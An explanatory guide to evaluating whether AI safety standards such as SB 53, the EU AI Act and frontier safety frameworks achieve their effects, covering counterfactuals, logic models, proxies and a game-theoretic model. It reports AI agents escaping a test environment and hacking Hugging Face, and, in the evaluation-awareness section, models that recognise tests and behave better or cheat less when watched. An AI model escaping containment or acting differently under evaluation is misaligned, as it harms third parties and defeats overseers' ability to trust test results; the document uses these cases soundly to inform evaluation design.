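# How to evaluate whether AI safety standards achieve their intended effects

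## What AI safety standards are and what it means for one to work

An AI safety standard is a written set of requirements or practices meant to make AI systems, or the way organisations develop them, safer. Some standards are voluntary and others are legally binding. They come from international standards bodies, AI companies, summits between governments and companies, and legislatures. They are all written in the expectation that developers who follow them will work differently, and that this will lower the risk or the amount of harm. Hardly anyone has tried to find out whether AI standards cause these changes.

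### Four kinds of standard

Standards professionals use the word "standard" narrowly, for a document that a recognised body approves after its members reach consensus. A current example is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. ISO describes it as the first international standard for an "AI management system", roughly the policies and routines through which an organisation governs its own AI. An organisation that follows it has to assess the risks and impacts of its AI, protect its data, and keep reviewing how well these measures work. The standard applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products, so both the developer of a diagnostic tool and a hospital that buys it can adopt the standard. Techopedia's *What is ISO/IEC 42001?* explains that an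 outside auditor can certify the organisation. The certificate covers the management system, not any particular model.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests such models, compared the twelve policies that existed in December 2025. Most pair a capability threshold with a promise about what the developer will do if a model crosses it. OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It promised not to deploy a model above that threshold until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions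 for halting development. All twelve also provided for revisions, so evaluators need to specify which version of a framework they assessed.

Companies also make joint public commitments. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more signed later, all agreeing to publish frameworks of this kind. Based on METR's count, at least eight of the twenty had not published one by December 2025. They had adopted the commitment, meaning they had declared that they would follow it, but had not complied with it.

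The fourth kind is the legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, made part of the voluntary practice mandatory. It covers "frontier developers", who train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number of companies under the law at five to eight.

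Each large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The other main duties are these:

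- With each new frontier model, a large developer publishes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and of any part that outside evaluators played in them.
- It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
- Every frontier developer reports a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
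- No frontier developer may retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act.

The act lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards and does not set how safe a model has to be. The state can fine a large developer that departs from what it chose, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company with a vague framework therefore faces less risk of a fine than one with a precise framework.

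The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger tools. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). One way for providers to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*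 lists its three parts as safety and security, transparency, and copyright.

### Passing a test, complying, and making a difference

In AI, "evaluation" usually means testing a model, such as checking whether OpenAI's newest model crosses the High threshold for biology. An audit can then check compliance, meaning whether OpenAI ran the test and held the model back as it had promised in its framework. Neither shows that the framework changed anything, since OpenAI might have done the same without it. For this reason, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) separates evaluating standards from evaluating AI systems. Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, wrote the report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it is the most direct treatment of the problem so far.

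A company may comply fully with a standard without becoming any safer if the standard only describes what it already did. A company may also meet only half of a standard's requirements and still be safer than it would otherwise have been.

Compliance can itself be hard to establish. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that no California law requires developers to undergo an audit. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

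A break-in in July 2026 shows how far compliance and safety can diverge. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's position was that the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the act's four types of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only where this materially increases catastrophic risk. On the state's reading, OpenAI could have fully complied with the incident-reporting rules even though the break-in happened. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company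 in November under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

### The effect is a difference

To say that a standard works is to say something about two states of the world:

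effect of the standard = outcome with the standard − outcome without it

Measuring a standard's effect means comparing what happened with the standard to what would have happened without it, for the same organisations over the same period. An evaluator can observe the first outcome but has to estimate the second, called the counterfactual, usually from a comparison group.

Lane illustrates the point with a figure that marks four outcomes. B is the outcome in the base year, before the intervention, and A is the outcome one year after it. A − B is the effect only if the outcome would have stayed the same that year without the intervention. If the outcome in a comparison group rose to C over the same period, the effect is A − C, and if it fell to D, the effect is A − D.

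Suppose outside experts tested 40 percent of adopters' new models before release in the base year and 70 percent a year after the adopters took up a standard, a gain of 30 percentage points. If the rate among comparable developers without the standard also began at 40 percent and rose to 60, the standard added only 10 points. If their rate fell to 30 percent, the standard added 40 points. If it rose to 80 percent, the standard left adopters' testing 10 points lower than it would otherwise have been, even though their rate rose.

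A company's circumstances can change within days of a standard taking effect. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, and the EU began enforcement on 2 August. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that in August the company said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. A study that compared OpenAI's practices before and after 2 August could easily credit the EU with changes that the company made because of the break-in.

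An evaluator also has to choose a counterfactual, which Lane notes may be the status quo, no standard, or a different standard. This choice matters a great deal for SB 53. The legislature found that the major developers had already established frameworks voluntarily, and Brookings judged that much of the law codifies what big companies already claimed to do. Compared with an otherwise identical world without SB 53, the law may have almost no effect on whether the largest developers have a framework.

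The law might still improve developers' reporting, which the legislature complained was not consistent and sufficient in every case. It might also stop companies from abandoning their promises when competition makes them harder to keep. A before-and-after comparison would miss this second benefit, because companies would carry on as before, whereas without the law they would have done less, as in Lane's case D.

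Whether a standard works also depends on which outcome it is judged by. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. The law could achieve that aim before it prevents any incidents.

### What distorts the comparison

Organisations that did not adopt a standard are rarely a fair match for those that did, which makes it hard to use them to estimate the counterfactual. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainties and measures that went beyond the AI Act. Companies that signed presumably already differed from Meta in their attitude to regulation, and perhaps in how they handled risk. If the signatories later have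 better safety records, part of the gap may be a selection effect, meaning a difference between adopters and non-adopters that existed before adoption. Legally required standards have the same problem. SB 53 selects companies by computing power and revenue, so the firms with the heaviest duties are larger than the rest.

A confounder is a factor that influences both adoption of a standard and the outcome. Money is a plausible example, because a company that can afford a large safety staff can also afford ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and the staff catch faults before release. Certified companies would then have fewer incidents even if certification did nothing. Lane suggests comparing how much each group changed rather than where each group ended up, a method economists call difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups, but not the effect of a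 hiring spree that coincides with certification.

Researchers sort a study's weaknesses by the kind of validity they threaten. Internal validity is how well a study shows that the standard caused the observed change. A large Californian developer that sells in Europe can be subject to SB 53, the EU rules, its Seoul commitment and its own framework at once. If its testing improves, researchers studying any one of these have to separate that one's effect from the others', and all four may have encouraged better testing at about the same time.

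Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. The number of incidents reported under SB 53 may be an incomplete measure of how often developers lose control of their systems, because on the state's reading it would leave out the Hugging Face break-in. Public disclosures may be little better. Xinhua reported that California's complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the allegation is correct, a count of the public cases would miss about two thirds of the incidents. A rising count could also come from either more incidents or franker reporting.

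External validity is how far a finding holds for other organisations, systems or times. New York and Illinois have frameworks similar to California's SB 53 that probably cover many of the same companies, so a finding about SB 53 might also hold there. It would be poor evidence of how ISO/IEC 42001 affects a hospital. It could also become outdated quickly, because a safeguard that worked for chatbots may fail for agents that can use stolen credentials.

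### Why so little evidence exists

Lane found very little work that tests whether standards of any kind achieve their goals. Most existing work is descriptive and tied to the particular technologies and markets where the standards were used. One reason is poor data, since the systems for tracking what investments in science achieve have been inadequate for decision-making. Another is that the field often treats developing a standard as an end in itself. Lane (2025) added in an earlier draft, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, that most standards bodies do not track the impact of their standards after completing them.

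For emerging technologies such as AI, Lane calls the literature even scarcer or nonexistent, possibly because the standards are often less mature than the technology and still changing. Even adoption is hard to observe. Purchases, downloads and citations are some evidence of it, but someone who downloads a standard may never apply it. Effects can also take a long time to appear. Lane notes that returns on agricultural research most commonly arrived 11 to 20 years after the investment, though the pace of AI might shorten this delay.

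Lane proposes evaluating AI standards with the methods that economists and medical researchers use for social programmes and treatments. Evaluators would set out the steps from a standard's inputs to its goals, then compare the measured results with an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. The World Bank and the Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, have long used such methods. According to Lane, nobody had yet applied the approach to AI standards, or to standards more generally, and the report offers it as a starting point for discussion.

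The proposal also covers only voluntary consensus standards, and it gives innovation and trust as much weight as reducing harm. Its counterfactual reasoning also applies to company frameworks and laws, but evaluators would need to choose new outcomes to measure. Lane assumes at one point that standards developed together with their users "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust", a claim that an evaluation ought to test. Lane does accept that evaluation will sometimes be impossible because there are too few cases or too many confounders. Frontier AI comes close to this, with five to eight companies under SB 53.

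## Stating testable hypotheses and choosing what to measure

A theory of change is a step-by-step account of how a standard should lead to its intended outcome. Evaluators can use it to check each step separately. This is important for frontier AI because SB 53 covers only five to eight companies, so evaluators will rarely see a clear difference in the final outcome and will learn mostly from the earlier steps.

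The discussion below uses a hypothetical example with invented figures. Suppose California amended SB 53 so that a large developer could release a new frontier model only after an outside evaluator had tested it for catastrophic risks. The act currently requires developers to disclose any role outside evaluators played, but does not require them to use any.

### From inputs to goals

Lane divides the life of a standard into inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and goals. The inputs are what a standards committee works with, such as experts' time, earlier research and comments from the standard's future users. The activities are the committee's work, and the outputs are the documents it publishes. The outcomes are what other people do with those documents, above all whether they adopt them. The goals are the final benefits, such as faster innovation and trustworthy AI.

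A standards body controls everything up to its outputs and very little after that, and measurement has mostly stopped at outputs too. Lane cites a NIST plan which found that few projects of the main international committee on AI standards had dealt with measurement, and none with monitoring the effects of deployed AI on society.

Lane's own example is record matching. Government agencies often hold separate records on the same people, and they increasingly use AI to work out which records belong together. A committee might publish standard terms for the matching methods. Agencies that adopt the terms can tell each other exactly how they matched their records and how reliable the method proved. Matching tools should then come into use sooner and contain fewer faults. Lane suggests comparing the sector with itself before it had shared terms, or with another sector that still has none.

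Evaluators need to explain how the stages connect as well as list them. In *How We Model Matters*, a guide from the consulting firm Abt Global, Lemire, Porowski and Mumma (2023) distinguish a logic model, which lists a programme's inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes, from a theory of change, which also specifies how these connect. They note that people often use the terms interchangeably.

How the stages connect greatly affects what an evaluator should expect to see. Outside testing might make models safer because testers find faults that the developer missed, in which case their reports should contain serious faults that are new to the developer. But it might also work because developers, knowing that someone else will look, fix more faults beforehand. The testers' reports could then be nearly empty even though the rule was working well, and an evaluator with only a list of stages would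 have no way to interpret them.

### A chain for safety standards

Lane treats adoption as the main outcome, reasoning that a standard has no value until people use it. For a safety standard, adoption is an early step, so a more suitable model follows the standard from publication to adoption, compliance, changed practice, lower risk and less harm. The standard can fail at any of these steps.

The publication step fails if the standard comes out too late for the technology it covers or is too vague to apply. For example, if the outside-testing rule did not define "outside", a developer could comply by hiring a firm it partly owns.

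A standard can fail because nobody adopts it. "If you just ask for standards, you're going to get a lot of standards," Lane said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, adding that this does not mean anyone will adopt them. In the NIST report, Lane points out that better publicity can help if organisations have not heard of a standard, whereas a standard that does not fit its purpose needs new goals. Companies can also sidestep a legal requirement, for instance by calling a new model an update of an old one.

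Compliance fails when organisations do not do what they promised, like the Seoul signatories that never published a framework. It can also be superficial: a developer might give an outside evaluator only two days with a model and count that as a test.

A standard doesn't change practice if the companies that comply were already doing what it requires. This is plausible for outside testing, because Anthropic has reported two sets of outside tests that California did not require. In one, METR tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 for their ability to speed up AI research. In the other, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran cybersecurity tests on Claude Opus 5.

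A standard may change what developers do without reducing risk. For example, evaluators might spend their time on questions about biology when the greater danger is an agent that breaks out of its test environment. Even if the standard reduces the risk from the models it covers, harm may not fall, because criminals can switch to a model from a developer it does not cover.

A standard can also lose most of its effect without any link breaking. Say 90 percent of the developers under the rule adopt it, 80 percent of those comply, and 60 percent of those that comply had not used outside testing before:

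0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43

The rule has changed practice at 43 percent of developers. If outside testing cuts a developer's risk by a quarter, average risk across all developers falls by only about 11 percent.

For each link, the table gives one hypothesis, one measure, and a result that would refute the hypothesis. The comparison developers are frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, which the amendment would not cover.

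| Link | Hypothesis | Measure | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The text is clear enough for different readers to apply it in the same way | Five lawyers separately judge which of last year's releases would have complied | They disagree about more than one release in ten |
| Adoption | Developers accept that the rule applies to them | Number of large developers whose frameworks promise outside testing of every new frontier model | Two or more make no such promise within six months |
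| Compliance | Outsiders test models properly before release | Share of new frontier models that a qualified outside evaluator tested for at least three weeks | The share is below 90 percent in the first year |
| Changed practice | Developers fix more serious faults before release than they otherwise would | Serious faults fixed per model before release, whoever found them | The number rises no more than at comparison developers |
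| Lower risk | Released models are harder to misuse and easier to control | Share of new attacks by a separate team that succeed against released models | The share falls by less than 10 percentage points more than at comparison developers |
| Less harm | Serious incidents become rarer | Serious incidents per million hours of use, from all available sources | After five years the rate has fallen no more than at comparison developers |

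The targets for publication, adoption and compliance are absolute because they measure only whether the rule is operating. The targets for faults fixed, attack success and incidents need a comparison because all three would change over time even without the rule.

### Checking the early links first

Full impact studies are expensive, and their results are usually disappointing. Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* describes sociologist Peter Rossi's "iron law" that the expected measured effect of a large social programme is zero. His "stainless steel law" adds that better-designed studies are more likely to find no effect. Both laws are about social programmes, and nobody knows whether AI standards do any better.

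Part of the trouble may be that funders send programmes into rigorous impact studies before anyone has checked that the programmes run as intended, as Epstein and Klerman argued in *When is a Program Ready for Rigorous Impact Evaluation?* (2012). They propose first checking programmes against what they call a falsifiable logic model, which is an ordinary logic model made specific enough to turn out wrong. For example, it would replace "outside evaluators will test models", which is hard to refute, with "outside evaluators will test 90 percent of new frontier models for at least three weeks in the first year".

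The evaluator then observes the programme in operation and compares its intermediate results with its own targets. This is cheaper and faster than a full study because it needs data only on the participants. A programme that misses its early targets is unlikely to achieve the later ones, so the funder can hold off on the full study. If developers released twelve frontier models in the first year of the outside-testing rule and outsiders properly tested seven, compliance would be 58 percent against a target of 90, and it would make little sense to start a five-year study of harm.

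Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because outsiders who tested all twelve models might have done so without the standard. A standard that works can also fail the check if the designers misunderstood how it works. If they had set a target for the number of new faults in outside evaluators' reports, a rule that led developers to fix those faults in advance would wrongly fail. The table therefore counts the faults fixed before release, regardless of who found them.

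When a programme fails its own logic model, someone has to decide whether to refine it or abandon it. *On the “When” of Social Experiments* (Epstein and Klerman, 2016) compares several views on this decision with the experience of one Social Innovation Fund grantee. For a safety standard, the decision depends largely on which link failed. If there were too few qualified evaluators to test all twelve models, the state could reasonably allow more time. The case for another attempt is weaker if evaluators had full access to every model and developers still changed nothing. Limiting the number of revisions at the start would help, since supporters can otherwise blame every failure on implementation.

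Lane similarly recommends starting with a feasibility study, and notes that randomised trials can be extremely expensive while studies of existing data can be quite cheap. But even a serious evaluation budget can be a small share of a programme's cost. A US task force on a proposed national AI research resource recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation, about 1 percent of the resource's proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

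### What to fix in advance

An evaluator who chooses the measure after seeing the data can nearly always find something that improved. If a useless standard has a 5 percent chance of appearing to succeed on any one measure, the chance of at least one apparent success across twenty independent measures is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Publishing the evaluation plan before seeing the data removes this freedom. Lane advises drawing up the theory of change with the organisations that will adopt a standard and the people it will affect, but leaving the evaluation itself to independent outsiders.

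For the outside-testing rule, the plan would have to settle the following:

- The exact version of the standard. The evaluator names the text in force on a particular date, along with any official guidance. If the state later loosens its definition of an outside evaluator, the results from before and after the change concern two different rules.
- Who is exposed to it. This means every developer that the rule covers, including those that ignore it. Leaving out the developers that ignore it would make the rule look better than it is. The plan should also name any developers that might follow the rule voluntarily, because they would blur the comparison.
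- The comparison. Here it is SB 53 in its present form, with voluntary outside testing. A comparison with no law at all would credit the amendment with whatever the original act had achieved.
- The main outcome. The evaluator picks one measure on which the verdict will rest, in this case the share of new attacks that succeed against released models.
- The time span. Two years might be reasonable. A shorter study could miss slow effects, and over a longer one so much else would change in AI that the rule's part would be hard to isolate.
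- The smallest effect that matters. Outside testing costs money and delays releases. The legislature might decide that this is worthwhile only if it cuts the success rate of attacks by at least 10 percentage points.
- Possible side effects. Developers might keep their strongest models for internal use, where the rule does not apply. Evaluators that live on developers' fees might go easy on them. More testing could itself cause incidents, given that the Hugging Face break-in began in a cybersecurity evaluation. Lane adds that governments can use technical standards to shut out foreign competitors.
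- The result that would count as failure. The rule fails if its estimated effect, including the margin of error, lies entirely below 10 points.

The last item separates evidence of failure from a lack of evidence. Suppose attacks succeeded 30 percent of the time against every developer's models before the rule. Two years later, they succeed 15 percent of the time against models from developers under the rule and 22 percent of the time against models from comparison developers. The first group improved by 15 points and the second by 8, so the estimated effect is 7 points. With a margin of error of 2 points, the effect lies between 5 and 9, and the rule has failed by its own criterion even though it did some good. With a margin of 6 points, the effect lies between 1 and 13, and it remains unclear whether the rule met its criterion. Wide margins are likely because there are so few frontier developers.

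### Collecting data before the rule takes effect

All of these calculations need a baseline, a record of how things stood before the standard. Lane calls for baseline data at every step of the chain, for both the group the standard targets and the comparison group, ideally collected from before the standard takes effect. Evaluators who start early get more reliable data and can spot problems with the rollout in time to fix them.

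Some information will be gone by the time an evaluator asks for it. Developers may not have recorded which faults they fixed before a release two years ago, or may remember only the fixes they are proud of. They also retire old models, so an evaluator who wants to compare models from before and after the rule on the same set of attacks has to arrange continued access to the old ones.

Developers may also start to change their practices before a rule binds them. Suppose outsiders tested 40 percent of new models when the legislature began to debate the amendment, 60 percent when it took effect, because developers had been preparing for it, and 70 percent a year later. The gain is 10 points if the baseline is the day the amendment took effect, but 30 points if it is the day the debate began. The longer period also includes more outside events, such as the Hugging Face break-in, so the evaluator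 needs figures from the comparison developers for the same period.

The baseline also has to record which dangers outsiders tested for. METR's work on the Claude 5.1 models and the UK institute's work on Opus 5 covered different dangers, but a yes-or-no record of outside testing would list both as "yes". If the rule then led outsiders to test every model for every catastrophic risk, that record would show no change at Anthropic, because the answer was already "yes".

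### Measuring harms that are rare or have never happened

Catastrophes on the scale that SB 53 covers are so rare that several years without one would be about as likely under a useless rule as under an excellent one. Evaluators therefore need a proxy measure, such as the success rate of attacks, to stand in for an outcome that is hard to observe.

The reasoning behind a proxy is roughly this:

harm avoided ≈ k × improvement in the proxy

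Here k is the amount of harm that goes with each point on the proxy. The reasoning holds only if the standard caused the improvement and k stays the same after the standard takes effect. If a harm has never occurred, there are no past cases to draw on, so evaluators have to estimate k by judgement.

Companies can undermine a proxy by optimising for it. A developer that knows which attacks an evaluator will use can train its model to resist those attacks without fixing its other weaknesses. The attacks' success rate then falls while the danger hardly changes, so k shrinks. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during the test. In the outside-testing example, a separate team writes new attacks for each round and keeps them secret. This makes it harder to train for the test, though a developer could still learn the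 team's general style.

Another problem is that scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) can rise just because models become more capable. A more capable model may be better at working out what a safe answer looks like. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, at resisting misuse, following the company's principles and avoiding false statements. If a safety standard had taken effect between the two releases, a before-and-after study would have attributed all of these improvements to the standard.

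The same progress can make models more dangerous. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cybersecurity, and attributed any skill it has there to general gains in capability. So a model might refuse more harmful requests than its predecessor and still give much more help to anyone who gets past its refusals. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing models of similar general ability and by measuring how much damage a successful attack allows, as well as how often attacks succeed.

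### When models recognise the test

Attack tests and safety benchmarks are useful only if models behave in them roughly as they do in real use. Some models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as reported in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's announcement published by AAP.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well models can distinguish evaluations from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to tell them apart. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google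 families. The researchers regard these figures as an upper bound, because they asked the models directly and a model might not consider the question unprompted. The figures also don't show whether a model that recognises a test behaves differently as a result.

The evidence on this conflicts. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes experiments in which researchers altered a model's awareness of being tested. Covert harmful behaviour increased when they removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. On this evidence, tests make models look safer than they are.

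In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite when they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged the evaluation's purpose. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Results may therefore depend on what a model believes a test is for, in which case the bias could go either way from one test to the next.

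Others have found that awareness of being tested has little effect on behaviour. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Counting such remarks can also miss models that recognise a test without saying so. *where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that Anthropic's Mythos acted on its awareness of a test but showed no sign of it in its written reasoning.

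Anthropic also looks inside its models for awareness of being tested. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

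Bias in test results is a danger to someone evaluating a standard if it grows as newer models get better at recognising tests. A constant bias would not matter much. If every test understated the success rate of attacks by 5 points, the error would cancel out when the evaluator subtracted one result from another. A small experiment shows how large the distortion could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of attempts without the line and 53 percent with it. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent without it and 7 percent with it.

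An evaluator who used the version with the line would conclude that cheating had fallen by 46 points between the two models. Without the line, it fell by 23 points, so half of the apparent improvement came from one sentence in the prompt. A standard that took effect between the two releases could have received credit for all 46 points. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

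A comparison group helps if its models have become better at recognising tests at the same pace, but not if the standard itself widens the gap. This could happen if developers under the outside-testing rule train their models on many more test-like situations.

An outside evaluator may also be unable to report a result if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A developer in this position would have complied fully with the outside-testing rule, but nobody would have learned whether the model was safe. The measure of compliance should therefore count only tests that end in a usable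 assessment.

Li and colleagues recommend publishing every safety result alongside a measure of how easily models recognise the test that produced it. OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between evaluations and real use, according to Hsu and Arnesen. An evaluator of the outside-testing rule could do the same on a smaller scale by disguising some of the attacks as ordinary requests. If attacks became less successful only when they looked like tests, the evaluator should not count the improvement as a reduction in risk. To check the disguised attacks against real use, the evaluator would need developers' records of real conversations, so the rule would have to give evaluators access to those records.

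## Formal models and expert forecasts

Evaluators can measure a standard's effects only once it is in force, but legislators and standards committees have to choose its terms before then. To inform that choice, they can build a formal model of how self-interested companies would respond to the standard, or ask experts to forecast how much it would reduce risk.

### A game between a developer and a specialist

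General-purpose AI often reaches the public through a second company. A medical software firm might take a language model, adapt it to patient records and sell the result to hospitals. A regulator could set safety requirements for the model's developer, for the specialist firm or for both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, compared these options with a game-theoretic model, which the journal PNAS published in July 2026. The game has four steps:

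1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer chooses a level of performance, α₀, and a level of safety, β₀, and pays for them.
3. The specialist raises these to α₁ and β₁ and pays for the increase.
4. The product earns revenue that depends on its final performance and safety. The developer gets a share δ and the specialist gets the rest.

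Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, each unit of performance or safety brings in one unit of revenue, and an improvement costs its own square, so every further step is more expensive than the last:

developer's profit = δ(α₁ + β₁) − α₀² − β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)(α₁ + β₁) − (α₁ − α₀)² − (β₁ − β₀)²

The specialist adds safety until any more would cost more than its share of the extra revenue, which happens once it has added (1 − δ)/2. The developer likewise stops at δ/2. If they split the revenue equally, the developer brings the product's safety level to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

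Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.45, which is less than the market already delivers. The developer now knows that the specialist has to get to 0.45 from wherever it starts. If the developer spends nothing on safety, it still receives half of 0.45, or 0.225. Its old choice brought in 0.25 and cost 0.0625, which left 0.1875. So the developer stops investing in safety, the specialist does all the work and stops at 0.45, and the product is less safe than it would be without the rule.

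Without the floor, the developer would do worse by contributing nothing. The specialist would add only its usual 0.25, and the developer's half of that would be 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it gets by contributing. With a floor, the developer does better by contributing nothing once half the floor exceeds 0.1875, so any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. The loss is greatest just above 0.375, where final safety falls by a quarter. With a floor somewhat above 0.5, the developer still contributes nothing, but the specialist has to make the product safer than it would be without a floor.

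The table shows five cases calculated with the same numbers. Profits include each company's earnings from performance, which the floors do not change here.

| Floors | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.45 for the specialist | 0 | 0.45 | 0.413 | 0.210 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0 | 0.60 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
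| 0.30 for the developer | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.373 | 0.400 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

In the last row both companies earn more than they would without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. They need a regulator to get there because each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but keeps only half of the revenue from it, so each does too little. If they promised each other to do more, the specialist would still earn most by adding its usual 0.25, rather than the promised 0.5, once the developer had gone to 0.5. The developer's profit would then fall to 0.313. Expecting this, the developer would not keep its promise either. Floors on both companies make the promise enforceable, so Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device.

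Backfiring is not peculiar to these numbers. Laufer and colleagues proved that with costs of this general shape, some weak floor on the specialist backfires if the following holds for each company:

c < min(√(ab), as/p, bp/s)

Here a and b measure how expensive performance and safety are, p and s are the revenue from a unit of each, and c measures how far work on one makes the other more expensive. In the example, c is 0 and the right-hand side is 1. The condition means that both companies would have invested in both performance and safety anyway. The proof that slightly higher floors on both companies can benefit both also requires that c not be too far below zero. If safety work makes performance much cheaper, forcing the companies to do more of it may not raise their profits.

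Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games in which the companies could renegotiate the revenue split after learning of the rule, and some safety floors still backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried. Floors on the developer alone never backfire in their model. This result does not apply directly to SB 53, which puts its duties on developers but sets no minimum level of safety.

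### What the backfiring result depends on

The most important assumption is that customers pay for safety. If they did not, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so safety would start at zero and a minimum standard could not lower it. A hospital will pay for software that makes fewer mistakes with patient records, but it has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, because the victims would be other people. Standards for ordinary product faults could therefore more plausibly backfire than standards for the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

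The specialist must also be able to make up for safety work the developer skips. In the game, a unit of safety counts the same whether the developer or the specialist adds it. In practice, a medical software firm can check a model's answers about drug doses but probably can't remove a tendency to deceive that arose in training. If the repair were too expensive, the specialist would drop out, and a developer that foresaw this would keep investing in safety.

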